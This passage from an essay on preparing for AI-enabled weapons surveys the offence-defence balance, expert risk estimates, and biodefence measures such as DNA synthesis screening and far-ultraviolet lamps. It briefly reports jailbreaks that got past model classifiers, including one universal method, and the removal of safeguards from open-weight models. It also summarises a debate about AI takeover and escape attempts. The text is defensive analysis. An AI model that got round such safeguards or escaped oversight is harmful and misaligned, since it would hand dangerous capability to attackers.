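A shift towards defence may not help if it is only partial. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model in which states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attackers have a moderate one. With a moderate attacker advantage, states have to buy a lot of weapons to deter attack, and the wars that do happen are large. When attackers have a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and do less harm. That last finding concerns wars between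 states and gives no reason to expect less harm from pandemics.

The best reply to the essay is that careful writers never assumed a single balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that "an" offence-defence balance is sometimes a more appropriate term than "the" balance, and define each one by its objective, form of conflict and participants. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, also confine their definition to a particular contest, comparing what an attacker must spend to take territory with what the defender has spent. The defender is also clear for some catastrophic risks. The essay accepts that a lone terrorist with a pathogen is always the attacker. A defence against that person threatens no government, unless it also makes it safer for a state to wage biological war. The essay's objection is much stronger for rivalries between nuclear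 powers, where a missile shield can be both a defence and a threat.

### Speeding up protection first

Bostrom introduced the term differential technological development in 2002. Nielsen defines it in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) as slowing the development of dangerous technologies while accelerating those that improve safety. This strategy follows from the exposure model, in which people can invent the defence sooner, deploy it faster or delay the attackers.

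Once research is fast, quicker deployment shortens exposure more than easier defence research or harder weapons research. At ten times today's research speed, cutting a year from the research a defence needs shortens exposure by about five weeks, as does adding a year to the research a weapon needs, whereas cutting a year from deployment shortens it by a full year. This favours spending on factories, stockpiles and quicker approval over more inventions, at least where researchers already know roughly what the defence would be.

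Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned the idea into an agenda that he calls defensive acceleration. He wants people to build protective technologies faster, instead of speeding up or slowing down all technology. He also prefers protection that doesn't depend on a powerful central authority, unlike the thorough surveillance that Bostrom considered. The Course Correct reports that OpenAI now describes its Rosalind Biodefense programme as a way to advance defensive acceleration in biology.

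The blog's author does not object to building defences but calls it naive to rely on innovation alone. He or she thinks alliances, investigations and capable institutions get too little attention. The exposure model supports this criticism, since institutions largely determine how long deployment takes.

Deciding which technologies count as protective is also difficult. A reasonable test is whether a technology still helps when attackers have it too, and whether it leaves rivals able to retaliate. Cleaning indoor air passes both parts. Missile shields fail the second because they can block retaliation, and a tool that finds software flaws passes the first only if the software's owners install the fixes.

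The value of a defence also depends on how long it lasts. If attackers find a way around a measure after ten years, it lowers the risk during those ten years but not afterwards. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that confusing the risk in one period with the total risk over all periods is one of the errors that make reducing existential risk look more valuable than it is.

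### What experts estimate

None of these models gives the size of the risk, so researchers have asked specialists for their judgement. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries for MIT's FutureTech group. They answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, they saw the others' anonymous answers and reasons and could change their own. For each of up to 24 risks, the specialists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

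On average, they gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities and a 21.0% chance from weapons and cyberattacks, if governments and companies took no new measures. With "pragmatic" measures, both figures fell to 12%.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported this as a one-in-five chance of harm that could kill millions, but the survey's threshold is much broader. It counts as catastrophic more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, so five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion without any deaths, though AI would be responsible for only part of those losses.

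Readers also can't add the figures together, because the categories for dangerous capabilities and for weapons overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could belong in both. The specialists thought each of the 24 risks had at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with new measures. If each chance were 5% and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 71%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because they never asked about the combined risk and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

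The estimates also depend on which specialists took part. Some volunteered through a public form, which people who worry about AI may be more likely to do. Each specialist rated only risks in their own area, so the number of answers per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) do, and they describe their own figures as a summary of beliefs, not calibrated frequencies.

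A second panel gave lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about any AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if one happened, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. These figures imply roughly a 15% chance by 2031. Saeri's specialists gave a higher probability to weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. Part of the gap may exist because their definition included intangible harms, but differences this large are a reason not to rely heavily on either number.

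The institute also asked how the speed of AI progress affects the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasters on both sides of the debate said that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt, though some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. This is the most direct evidence that informed people expect speed to raise total risk as well as yearly risk. But the two scenarios differ in capability as well as speed. By 2030, AI matches or surpasses the best humans in the rapid scenario, while in the slow one it is still only a capable assistant. To separate the effect of speed from that of capability, the comparison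 would have to follow the slow scenario until its AI became equally powerful.

Taken at face value, the answers for rapid progress imply a risk of about 0.2% a year from 2030 to 2050 and about 0.1% a year after that. This drop matches the later half of the Kuznets curve that Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe, but it could also mean that people find it hard to imagine distant dangers.

Surveys can also measure how much risk people are willing to accept. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the US national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept to lead the world in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

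Estimates like these are too uncertain to settle whether speed raises total risk, but they can help with decisions that don't need a precise number. Suppose a catastrophe costs only $100 billion, the financial threshold in the survey by Saeri and colleagues. Cutting the chance of one from 21% to 12% would then save $9 billion on average over five years. If the specialists had overestimated the risk tenfold, the saving would still be $900 million. Whether that is worth the price depends on which measures would achieve the cut, and the survey didn't cover that question.

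## What cannot be left to later AI

Defences may fall behind new weapons because people have to build and install the defences at an ordinary pace. One answer is to let later AI solve the problem. If that works, governments need to do little about new weapons except make sure that superintelligence is aligned.

### The case for waiting

The argument for deferral is that work on anything except alignment achieves almost nothing, however superintelligence turns out. If it is badly misaligned, it will take over, and a stockpile of masks or a treaty on drones will make no difference. If it is aligned, it will design better masks and draft better treaties than people can, and do so sooner.

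Waiting also lets a government learn which dangers are real before it commits scarce money and skilled people to guarding against them. A government that had believed Bill Joy's forecast in 2000 might have spent 25 years preparing for molecular assemblers that nobody has built.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people should leave many projects until later, and they give the search for new drugs as an example. If AI is about to make that search much faster, a chemist who looks for candidates by hand today helps only the patients who need a drug before then.

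They reject deferral as a general policy, though, because an aligned superintelligence would help only if it arrived early enough for people to act on its advice before the danger, and if those in charge chose to listen. Preparation could also matter if AI turned out to be misaligned. A weapon could cause a catastrophe before any AI was capable of taking over, and defences might hinder a misaligned AI that wasn't yet overwhelmingly powerful, since a pathogen would be as useful to it as to a terrorist.

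### Dangers that arrive before the help

Suppose that AI able to deal with a danger arrives in *H* years, that putting its defence in place then takes *L* years, and that the danger arrives in *D* years. A government that waits for the AI leaves people exposed for

H + L − D

years. If *H* is 5, *L* is 3 and a new pathogen becomes possible in 6 years, waiting leaves two years of exposure. A slower programme that took people five years without AI's help would be ready a year early if it started now. But if the danger is 15 years away, a government can wait for the AI and still have seven years to spare.

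*H* may be larger than *D* because causing a problem can take less ability than solving it. An AI system that can help design a pathogen may be far from able to organise the protection of several billion people. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that a group might use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country, and that the superintelligence that came later would then work for that group.

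A slower intelligence explosion could make this interval longer. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill guessed that fully automated AI research would produce three to five years of progress in one year, rather than ten or more. If ten years of ordinary AI progress separated a system that could help attackers from one that could protect everyone, the interval would last one year at ten times today's speed, but two to three years at the speed MacAskill guessed. People would have more time to prepare, but they would have to manage the risk for longer without superintelligent help.

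People who favour deferral also have to assume that superintelligence will be as useful as they hope. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) examines a proposal to accept worse climate change in the short term while developing an AI that would then fix it. It concludes that nobody has sufficient reason to think such an AI is close enough to justify substantial risks. Neglecting a defence because we expect later AI to save us is a similar gamble.

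Sometimes it is better to delay a danger until later AI can help with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries could agree not to launch missions beyond the Solar System until they have thought harder about who should own what lies there. Delay also suits mirror bacteria well, because nobody can make them yet and few people would lose much by waiting.

### Opportunities that close early

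Some actions are possible only before an intelligence explosion, even if the danger comes late. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how many drones they build once factories can produce them in vast numbers. Early rules can last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the last major agreement on outer space has stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. A weak rule could last just as long, which is a reason to negotiate carefully as well as early.

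Other actions take years because they depend on people. An AI could draft a treaty in minutes, but governments would still have to trust each other enough to sign it. Officials who knew nothing about pathogens or missile defence would need time to learn. Elections also follow a fixed timetable, so if technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, a four-year presidential term would cover forty years' worth of inventions.

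Agreements are also easier to reach before anyone knows who will lead. Suppose the United States and China could each guarantee themselves 20% of the world's resources after superintelligence, whoever won the race. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a government should prefer this to a 20% chance of controlling everything. The average share is the same, so the preference depends on the first fifth being worth more than each later one. If the value of resources rose with their square root, the guaranteed share would be worth 45% as much as controlling everything, and the gamble only 20%. A government that cared mainly about being stronger than its rival might still choose to gamble.

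The equivalent bargain for weapons would be a promise by both countries that whichever one led would not use its lead to disarm the other. Both might welcome such a promise today, but the eventual leader would have little reason to keep it. Fearon identified this commitment problem as a cause of war, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making these promises credible would be very challenging.

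### Which technologies can wait

The table applies these tests to each technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't estimate how long each defence would take, so the lead times are rough judgements. The last column gives the confidence level for each row.

| Technology | Likely arrival | Lead time of the defence | Is waiting reasonable? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapons | First, and partly here | Days or months to repair software, years to replace old equipment | No, especially for power and water systems | High |
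| Engineered pathogens | Early, but after cyber weapons | Years to manufacture and install equipment | No | Fairly high |
| Mirror bacteria | Later than ordinary pathogens | Limits on research could start now, but no known defence would protect whole ecosystems | No for the limits, partly for treatments | Moderate |
| Drone swarms | When factories can mass-produce autonomous drones | Years for norms, months or years for interceptors | Partly | Low |
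| Missile shields that threaten retaliation | Uncertain | Years for agreements, decades for new submarines | No for talks, partly for equipment | Low |
| Much larger nuclear arsenals | Late, after industry has grown | Years for treaties | Partly, since a build-up would take time | Moderate |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Probably last | Unknown | Yes, apart from training a few experts | Moderate |
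| Unforeseen weapons | Unknown | Unknown | Only general preparation is possible | Low |

Defense against pathogens is the clearest case for starting early. AI might invent a better filter or lamp in a week, but making millions of them and fitting them in buildings would still take years, at least until capable robots were common. It is uncertain when a dangerous new pathogen will become possible, and if the laboratory barriers hold for another twenty years, much of an early stockpile will have expired unused.

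For atomically precise manufacturing, by contrast, MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now, though they would like a few people to develop expertise in case it affects other problems. This seems right, since a defence designed today would probably be aimed at the wrong threat.

The rows on drones and nuclear weapons are less certain because they depend on industrial growth. Governments could probably wait to build interceptors, because any built now would be obsolete within a few years. They have less reason to delay discussing missile defence, because a rival may react to a system long before it works.

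### Better decisions in general

MacAskill and Moorhouse devote much of their chapter on preparation to measures that would help with many problems, including ones nobody has foreseen.

They want developers to build AI tools that forecast events, check arguments and advise governments. A forecasting tool could warn officials which areas of research were likely to produce weapons. Suppose 5 of 1,000 research projects are dangerous, and a tool catches 4 of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. Officials would receive about 54 warnings, 50 of them false. That would still be a great help, because experts could examine 54 projects properly but not 1,000. But it would be harder to know whether the tool was that accurate, because a good record on questions that resolve within months doesn't show that it can recognise a new kind of weapon, and there are few past cases to test it on.

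Officials can benefit from such advice only if they have access to the models that give it. In early 2025, civil servants doing sensitive work in the United States and Britain could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing at the time, recommend changing procurement rules, arranging confidentiality with developers and training staff in advance. Filters that stop attackers from asking about dangerous biology could also block biodefence officials. These officials would need special access, and developers would have to check who was using it.

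A flattering AI adviser might encourage a leader who wanted to strike first, while another might raise objections or refuse to plan the attack. Developers write specifications for how their models should behave, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want them to decide in advance what a model should do in rare situations with very high stakes. Forethought's later *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes an independent body to test whether models follow these specifications.

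Because people tend to ignore gradual change, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger point to mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Anthropic's own rating of a similar share had reached 26% by August 2026, so a trigger like this might not be far off. However, it would need to be measured independently, and it would give little information about how fast research was moving.

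A trigger based on AI research is also a poor guide to when a particular weapon will become a threat. For pathogens, a better trigger might be a trial in which novices with AI completed most of the laboratory work. But if a defence takes three years to install and the trigger comes two years before the danger, the defence will be a year late. Triggers therefore suit quick measures, such as restricting access to a model, much better than building factories or stockpiles.

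Finally, MacAskill and Moorhouse want competent and responsible people in charge. Governments could pay experts more and stop rejecting skilled applicants who lack formal qualifications. AI researchers could refuse as a group to work for companies or governments that crossed certain lines, although they would lose most of their influence once AI could do their jobs. Their refusal might matter a great deal if the government building a missile shield needed them. Empowering responsible leaders is harder, because rivals rarely agree on who is responsible.

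### AI tools that reduce risk

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt make the fullest case for speeding up useful AI in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). Several of the tools they propose concern weapons directly. Screening systems could stop people from ordering the materials for a dangerous virus, and monitoring could detect an outbreak while it was still small enough to contain. AI inspectors might check a country for forbidden weapons programs without revealing its other secrets. Better information security would make it harder to steal a powerful model.

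Companies will build the most profitable tools anyway, so outside effort might bring those forward by only weeks or months. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think such effort could bring forward less profitable or harder-to-envision tools by many months or even years. Biodefence plausibly belongs in this group, since much of its benefit goes to people who never pay for it. Researchers could collect training data, write tests for developers to aim to pass, persuade companies to reserve computing power, or prepare institutions to adopt a tool as soon as it works.

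Developing a defence even slightly earlier might put it ahead of the corresponding attack. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive scenario, AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, so a tool that arrives six months early is available while research effort grows fivefold. Arriving early helps only if people use the tool, so a screening system would bring no benefit if suppliers ignored it.

Forethought also warns that commitment tools could make extortion more credible and that coordination tools could help a small clique keep power. Still, one organisation can usually build a protective tool alone, while delaying a dangerous one often requires many competitors to agree. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt judge, without giving a calculation, that roughly 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on protective tools now, rising to more than half later.

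### What the agenda leaves out

The preparation chapter in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" has detailed parts on digital minds and the governance of space, but none on destructive technologies. MacAskill and Moorhouse address those in a few sentences elsewhere, recommending germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors, stockpiles of advanced protective equipment, and systems to identify and track new pathogens, all as soon as possible. They give no comparable list for drones or nuclear arsenals.

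MacAskill and Moorhouse say that their choice of topics doesn't mean others are unimportant, and that people already discuss bioweapons more than most of the problems on their list. This is a fair reason to say less about pathogens, but a weaker one for omitting costs and timetables, which a government would need before deciding what to start first. They also defend early action by arguing that much of it costs little if the intelligence explosion never comes. This is true of trigger points and training, but the defences that take longest to install are also among the most expensive.

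The most detailed published criticism concerns alignment. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, objected under MacAskill and Moorhouse's forum announcement that they had assumed people could control superintelligence at all. He put the chance of AI takeover at about 90% and called for a global moratorium. He also complained that the paper never mentions a pause. Moorhouse replied that he thought avoiding a takeover was more likely than not, but accepted that perhaps they should have emphasised pausing as an option. (For their proposals to slow the explosion, see "Agreements between states and a slower pace".)

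Moorhouse also argued that even a large disagreement about the chance of takeover needn't make other work worthless. Someone who puts that chance at 60% thinks there is a 40% chance that other problems will matter, compared with 99% for someone who puts it at 1%, so other work is about 0.4 times as valuable to the first person as to the second. At Colbourn's estimate of 90%, it is about 0.1 times as valuable. Colbourn replied that even this was too high, because the only way to avoid takeover was to stop building superintelligence, which would make the other work redundant.

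Someone who wants a moratorium on superintelligence has more reason to prepare early defences against highly destructive weapons. Under a moratorium, people would still have the AI models that already existed, and biology would continue to advance, but they would have no superintelligence to protect them.

Another reader, Sharmake, challenged Colbourn's claim that alignment could fail at most once in ten trillion times. Sharmake thought an AI would probably get only hundreds or thousands of real chances to escape, and that 90% or 99% reliability might be enough because developers could learn from the first attempt they caught. The argument depends mostly on that learning. If an AI had 1,000 independent chances and developers learned nothing, keeping the total risk below 10% would require a failure rate of about one in 10,000.

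People who doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion may still have reason to prepare now. Toby Ord thinks AI that improves itself probably won't cause one, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He still wants people to start now on a mix of projects that would be useful whether AI matched human abilities next year or after 2040. If AI took until 2040 to reach that level, people would have to manage any weapon developed before then without its help.

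For strategy research that matters only if AI help comes late, a commenter on *Which questions can't we punt?* suggests considering the late-help case separately, instead of estimating the work's ordinary value and reducing it by the chance that help arrives in time. The same applies to defences. Suppose there is a 30% chance that help comes late, and a stockpile would lower the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points in that case but by only one in ordinary circumstances. Counting only the late-help case, the stockpile's expected benefit is 30% of three points, or 0.9. Using its ordinary value would give 0.3. A planner who reasons this way would also favour defences that people can make and use without advanced AI.

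## Preparing against biological attack

The measures that MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend against pathogens, such as germ-killing light and protective equipment, take effect only after someone has released one. Governments and companies can also act earlier by withholding the knowledge or materials an attacker needs. This is usually cheaper and quicker than refitting buildings, but it doesn't protect against natural diseases or attackers who already have what they need.

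### Access to knowledge

AI companies train their models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. Users keep finding ways around this training, so some companies add classifiers, which are separate AI models that read a conversation and stop it if it becomes dangerous.

In automated tests that Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's training from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computing power needed by about 24% and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then invited the public to try to break the system. Four people got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a single method that worked on every level. Classifiers therefore make misuse much harder, but a skilled and patient person may still succeed.

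The 0.38-point increase in refusals may understate the effect on legitimate users, because the extra refusals fall mainly on biologists. If biology made up 1% of all requests and accounted for every extra refusal, an extra 38% of biology requests would be refused. The real figure is probably much lower, but vaccine researchers ask many of the same questions as attackers.

Vetted access is meant to reduce this burden. A company checks a researcher's identity, employer and purpose, and then relaxes the filters for that person. These checks are easy for a researcher at a well-known university and harder for one at a start-up or a laboratory abroad. A purpose is also hard to judge from a description, as Anthropic found with the poxvirus grant application that passed its filters.

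These controls will probably matter more as models improve. In the Boston laboratory trial, the models often gave novices wrong advice, according to an analysis by SecureBio and RAND that Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarises.

Some governments now require developers to manage this danger. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists help with biological weapons as one of those risks. A California law that took effect in 2026 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Neither law specifies which biology questions a company's models must refuse.

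Filters on closed models mainly delay misuse, because open-weight models are about four months behind and users can remove their safeguards. Developers of open-weight models can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training fairly small models on text with material related to biological threats removed. The models resisted extensive retraining on such material, and the filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. A model that can search the internet might find the information itself, and it is unclear how well the method would work for the largest models, which can infer facts missing from their training data.

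Specialised design tools are less well protected than chatbots. Transformer reports that most of them are open-source and lack guardrails.

### Access to materials

A laboratory that needs a gene usually orders it from a company that makes DNA. The company can compare the requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) that it assessed more than 200 other points where someone might intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as screening DNA orders. An order for part of the smallpox genome may reveal a great deal about what the customer intends, unlike an order for a pipette.

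The industry is also small enough to regulate. Roughly 200 suppliers worldwide sell gene-length DNA, and about 70% of them are in China, the United States and the European Union. An attacker can't easily make such DNA at home, but buying it is becoming more affordable. The DNA for one viral genome costs less than a three-hundredth of what it did in 2002.

Many large suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. Others don't, because screening costs money and brings them little direct benefit. In IFP's model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% makes almost no difference to protection, but protection improves quickly once the share passes 50% or 60%. IFP's target is for more than 80% of suppliers to screen, with 90% recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

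A simplified example shows why it matters that suppliers report dangerous orders as well as refuse them. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders, each of them recognises 90% of dangerous ones, and an attacker picks suppliers at random. The attacker's first order then has a 28% chance of success. If suppliers only refuse, the attacker can try elsewhere and has a 63% chance of success within three attempts. If the first refusal is reported and leads to an arrest, the chance stays at 28%.

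IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, so car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it. The comparison is a little too optimistic, because someone who steals cars for a living will eventually pick one with a transmitter, while an attacker might need to succeed only once.

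Tests have shown that determined buyers can still get past today's screening, and some ways of making a pathogen don't depend on synthetic DNA.

### The open letter and the new rules

In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking the US Congress to require suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids to check sequences and customers, and to keep records so that investigators can trace a threat that gets through. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which helped organise the letter, gives the text and signatories in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

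According to the letter, the evidence on present-day biological threats is "genuinely mixed", and the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. The list of signatories supports this, since it includes Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a normal technology, as well as scientists, former security officials and executives of companies that make DNA.

Some of the signatories also have a commercial interest. AI companies were asking Congress to regulate another industry, and DNA suppliers that already screen would benefit if their competitors had to do the same. That isn't a reason to reject the proposal, since suppliers that don't screen save money by putting everyone else at risk.

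The US government acted in part five months later. On 5 November, the White House issued a policy that requires anyone receiving federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

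The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New machines may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't apply to laboratories without federal funding, and a later president could change it. *New US rules on synthetic DNA* (Wang Fang, 2026) reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, still considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but worries that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

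Two bills before Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, introduced in January by Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. The department would audit suppliers and test them at random with simulated dangerous orders. Violations could cost companies up to $750,000 and individuals up to $500,000. The other, H.R. 10197, was introduced in the House in August and immediately sent to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*.

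Any bill that this Congress doesn't pass will lapse in January 2027. NTI wants the two bills merged and enacted early in the next Congress. Since the Senate version allows a year for rulemaking, its requirements would probably not bind suppliers before 2028. A narrower bill, which reached the Senate in July according to BillTrack50, would authorise $5 million a year from 2027 to 2031 for NIST's work on screening.

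The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which otherwise mostly loosens rules for the industry. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024 and later made mandatory screening a priority. IFP wrote in June 2026 that governments had yet to put any mandate into effect.

Rules in one large market can also influence suppliers elsewhere. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American purchasing requirements could spread screening around the world without a treaty. IFP found at least one German supplier that had adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

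Checking the sequence is cheap, and AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists several free tools for this. Customer checks cost more, but IFP cites a study in which an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and was at least as accurate.

IFP also cites a British analysis that found £3.50 of benefit for every £1 spent on mandatory screening, with a net gain of £150 million a year. These figures imply annual costs of about £60 million and benefits of about £210 million. The benefits depend on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows, but screening would still pay for itself if they were only a third as large as estimated.

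### Cleaner indoor air

Ultraviolet light kills microbes by damaging their genetic material and proteins. Conventional germ-killing lamps can also injure skin and eyes, so they have to shine above people's heads or in empty rooms. Far-ultraviolet light has a shorter wavelength, around 222 nanometres. The dead outer layer of the skin and the film of tears on the eye absorb most of it before it reaches living cells, so it can shine while people are in the room.

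Eadie and colleagues (2022) tested five far-ultraviolet lamps in a room-sized chamber with three air changes an hour while continuously spraying bacteria into the air. The lamps cut the number of live airborne bacteria by 98.4%, equivalent to another 184 air changes an hour. In a later test at Columbia University, lamps reduced infectious airborne virus by 99.8% in an occupied room where staff cleaned mouse cages.

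These tests measured microbes in the air, not illness in people. Someone standing close to an infected person may breathe in the virus before the light destroys it, and people also infect each other at home, where there may be no lamps. In the 1940s, William Wells found far less measles in Philadelphia classrooms with conventional ultraviolet lamps than in those without, but later school trials found much weaker effects, perhaps because children caught the disease elsewhere. Nobody has yet shown that far-ultraviolet light can slow an epidemic across a city.

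Some questions about the lamps' safety are also unresolved. In 2022 an American standards body raised its limit for eye exposure to about seven times the international limit, so a lamp that meets the American limit may exceed the international one. The lamps also produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs and reacts with other chemicals in the air, so rooms still need ventilation.

American commercial buildings have about 97 billion square feet of floor space. If one $500 lamp were enough for 500 square feet, equipping all of these buildings would take nearly 200 million lamps and cost about $97 billion, excluding installation. Starting with hospitals, airports and care homes would cost less and could provide the missing evidence on how the lamps affect illness.

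Ventilation and filters are more familiar. In a room where the air mixes well, raising the rate from two to five air changes an hour cuts the concentration of airborne virus by 60%. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends at least five. In a study of more than 10,000 classrooms in Italy's Marche region, pupils in rooms with mechanical ventilation had at least a 74% lower risk of catching COVID-19. The researchers didn't assign ventilation at random, so other differences between the schools may explain part of the lower risk.

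A school can put a portable filter in a classroom within days, but installing new ducts may take years, and better ventilation can raise heating bills. Filters and ventilation also work against ordinary colds and influenza, so a building's owner benefits even if there is never an attack.

### Stockpiled respirators

Respirators can protect people in places where nobody has cleaned the air. An N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of the particles that are hardest to catch, though some air leaks in around the edges. US workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted N95 reduces the wearer's exposure tenfold.

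A mask's fit and filtration matter only if people wear it. A randomised trial in rural Bangladesh, covering about 340,000 adults, used free masks and encouragement to raise mask-wearing from 13% to 42%. Symptomatic COVID-19 confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9%. The trial used cloth and surgical masks, which protect less well than respirators, and most people still didn't wear one. If a disease killed half of those it infected, many more people would probably wear masks, provided they had them.

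In early 2020, the US national stockpile contained about 12 million N95 respirators, although officials thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion in a year. By January 2022 it had more than 750 million, or roughly two for each American. That supply would not last long, because people usually throw respirators away after limited use.

Reusable rubber respirators last much longer than disposable ones, and their best filters stop at least 99.97% of particles. Buying one for each of 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, assuming a price of $30 each. This would help keep food, water and electricity supplies running while everyone else stayed at home. The main uncertainty is whether officials could distribute the respirators quickly, and whether millions of people who had never worn one could fit it properly.

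### How less transmission changes an epidemic

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when *R* is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. In the *n*th round of infection, an outbreak that began with 100 cases produces about 100 × *R*^*n* new cases, as long as most people are still susceptible.

Suppose *R* is 2.5 without precautions and 60% of infections happen in public buildings. If cleaner air prevents 70% of those, it prevents 42% of all infections, and *R* falls to 2.5 × 0.58, or 1.45. If respirators then prevent 40% of the remaining infections, *R* falls to 0.87. The last column assumes that people mix at random and become immune after infection.

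| Measures | *R* | New cases in the tenth round | Share of people eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | about 950,000 | 89% |
| Cleaner air | 1.45 | about 4,100 | 55% |
| Cleaner air and respirators | 0.87 | about 25 | Almost nobody |

Cleaner air prevents less than half of the infections in each round of transmission, but after ten rounds it has reduced new cases more than 200-fold. If each round takes five days, ten rounds take 50 days.

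Some diseases are much harder to stop. The same measures would reduce an *R* of 10 only to about 3.5, and the epidemic would keep growing quickly. To stop an epidemic, people have to prevent more than 1 − 1/*R* of infections, which is 60% when *R* is 2.5 and 90% when it is 10. The example also assumes that the lamps, filters and respirators are in place when the outbreak begins.

### Early detection

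Most disease surveillance looks for known microbes. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or a swab, and computers then search for sequences that are unusual or rapidly becoming more common. This could detect a previously unknown pathogen.

Even modest improvements in detection can give weeks of extra warning. If cases double every four days, a system that raises the alarm when one person in 10,000 has caught the disease will do so about 27 days earlier than one that raises it when one in 100 has.

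The CDC's programme for testing volunteers among arriving air travellers shows that sampling can give useful early warning. It found one new branch of the Omicron variant of COVID-19 a week before any other report in the United States, and a second 43 days before. Detecting an entirely unfamiliar pathogen is harder than detecting a variant of a known virus, because most samples contain many harmless microbes that scientists have never studied, and a rare virus may leave very few fragments among billions.

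AI may help to identify pathogens. According to Homeland Security News Wire, a start-up called Radical Numerics claims that its model can identify both natural pathogens and ones designed with AI. The claim needs independent tests, including a count of false alarms. Officials who have received many false alarms may respond too slowly to a real one, and the weeks gained by detection are useful only if somebody acts.

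### Vaccines and drugs

Vaccines arrived faster during the COVID-19 pandemic than in any earlier one, but most of the time went on work that computers couldn't do. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only those two days. The first volunteer received an injection in March, and American regulators authorised the first vaccines in December, eleven months after the sequence was published.

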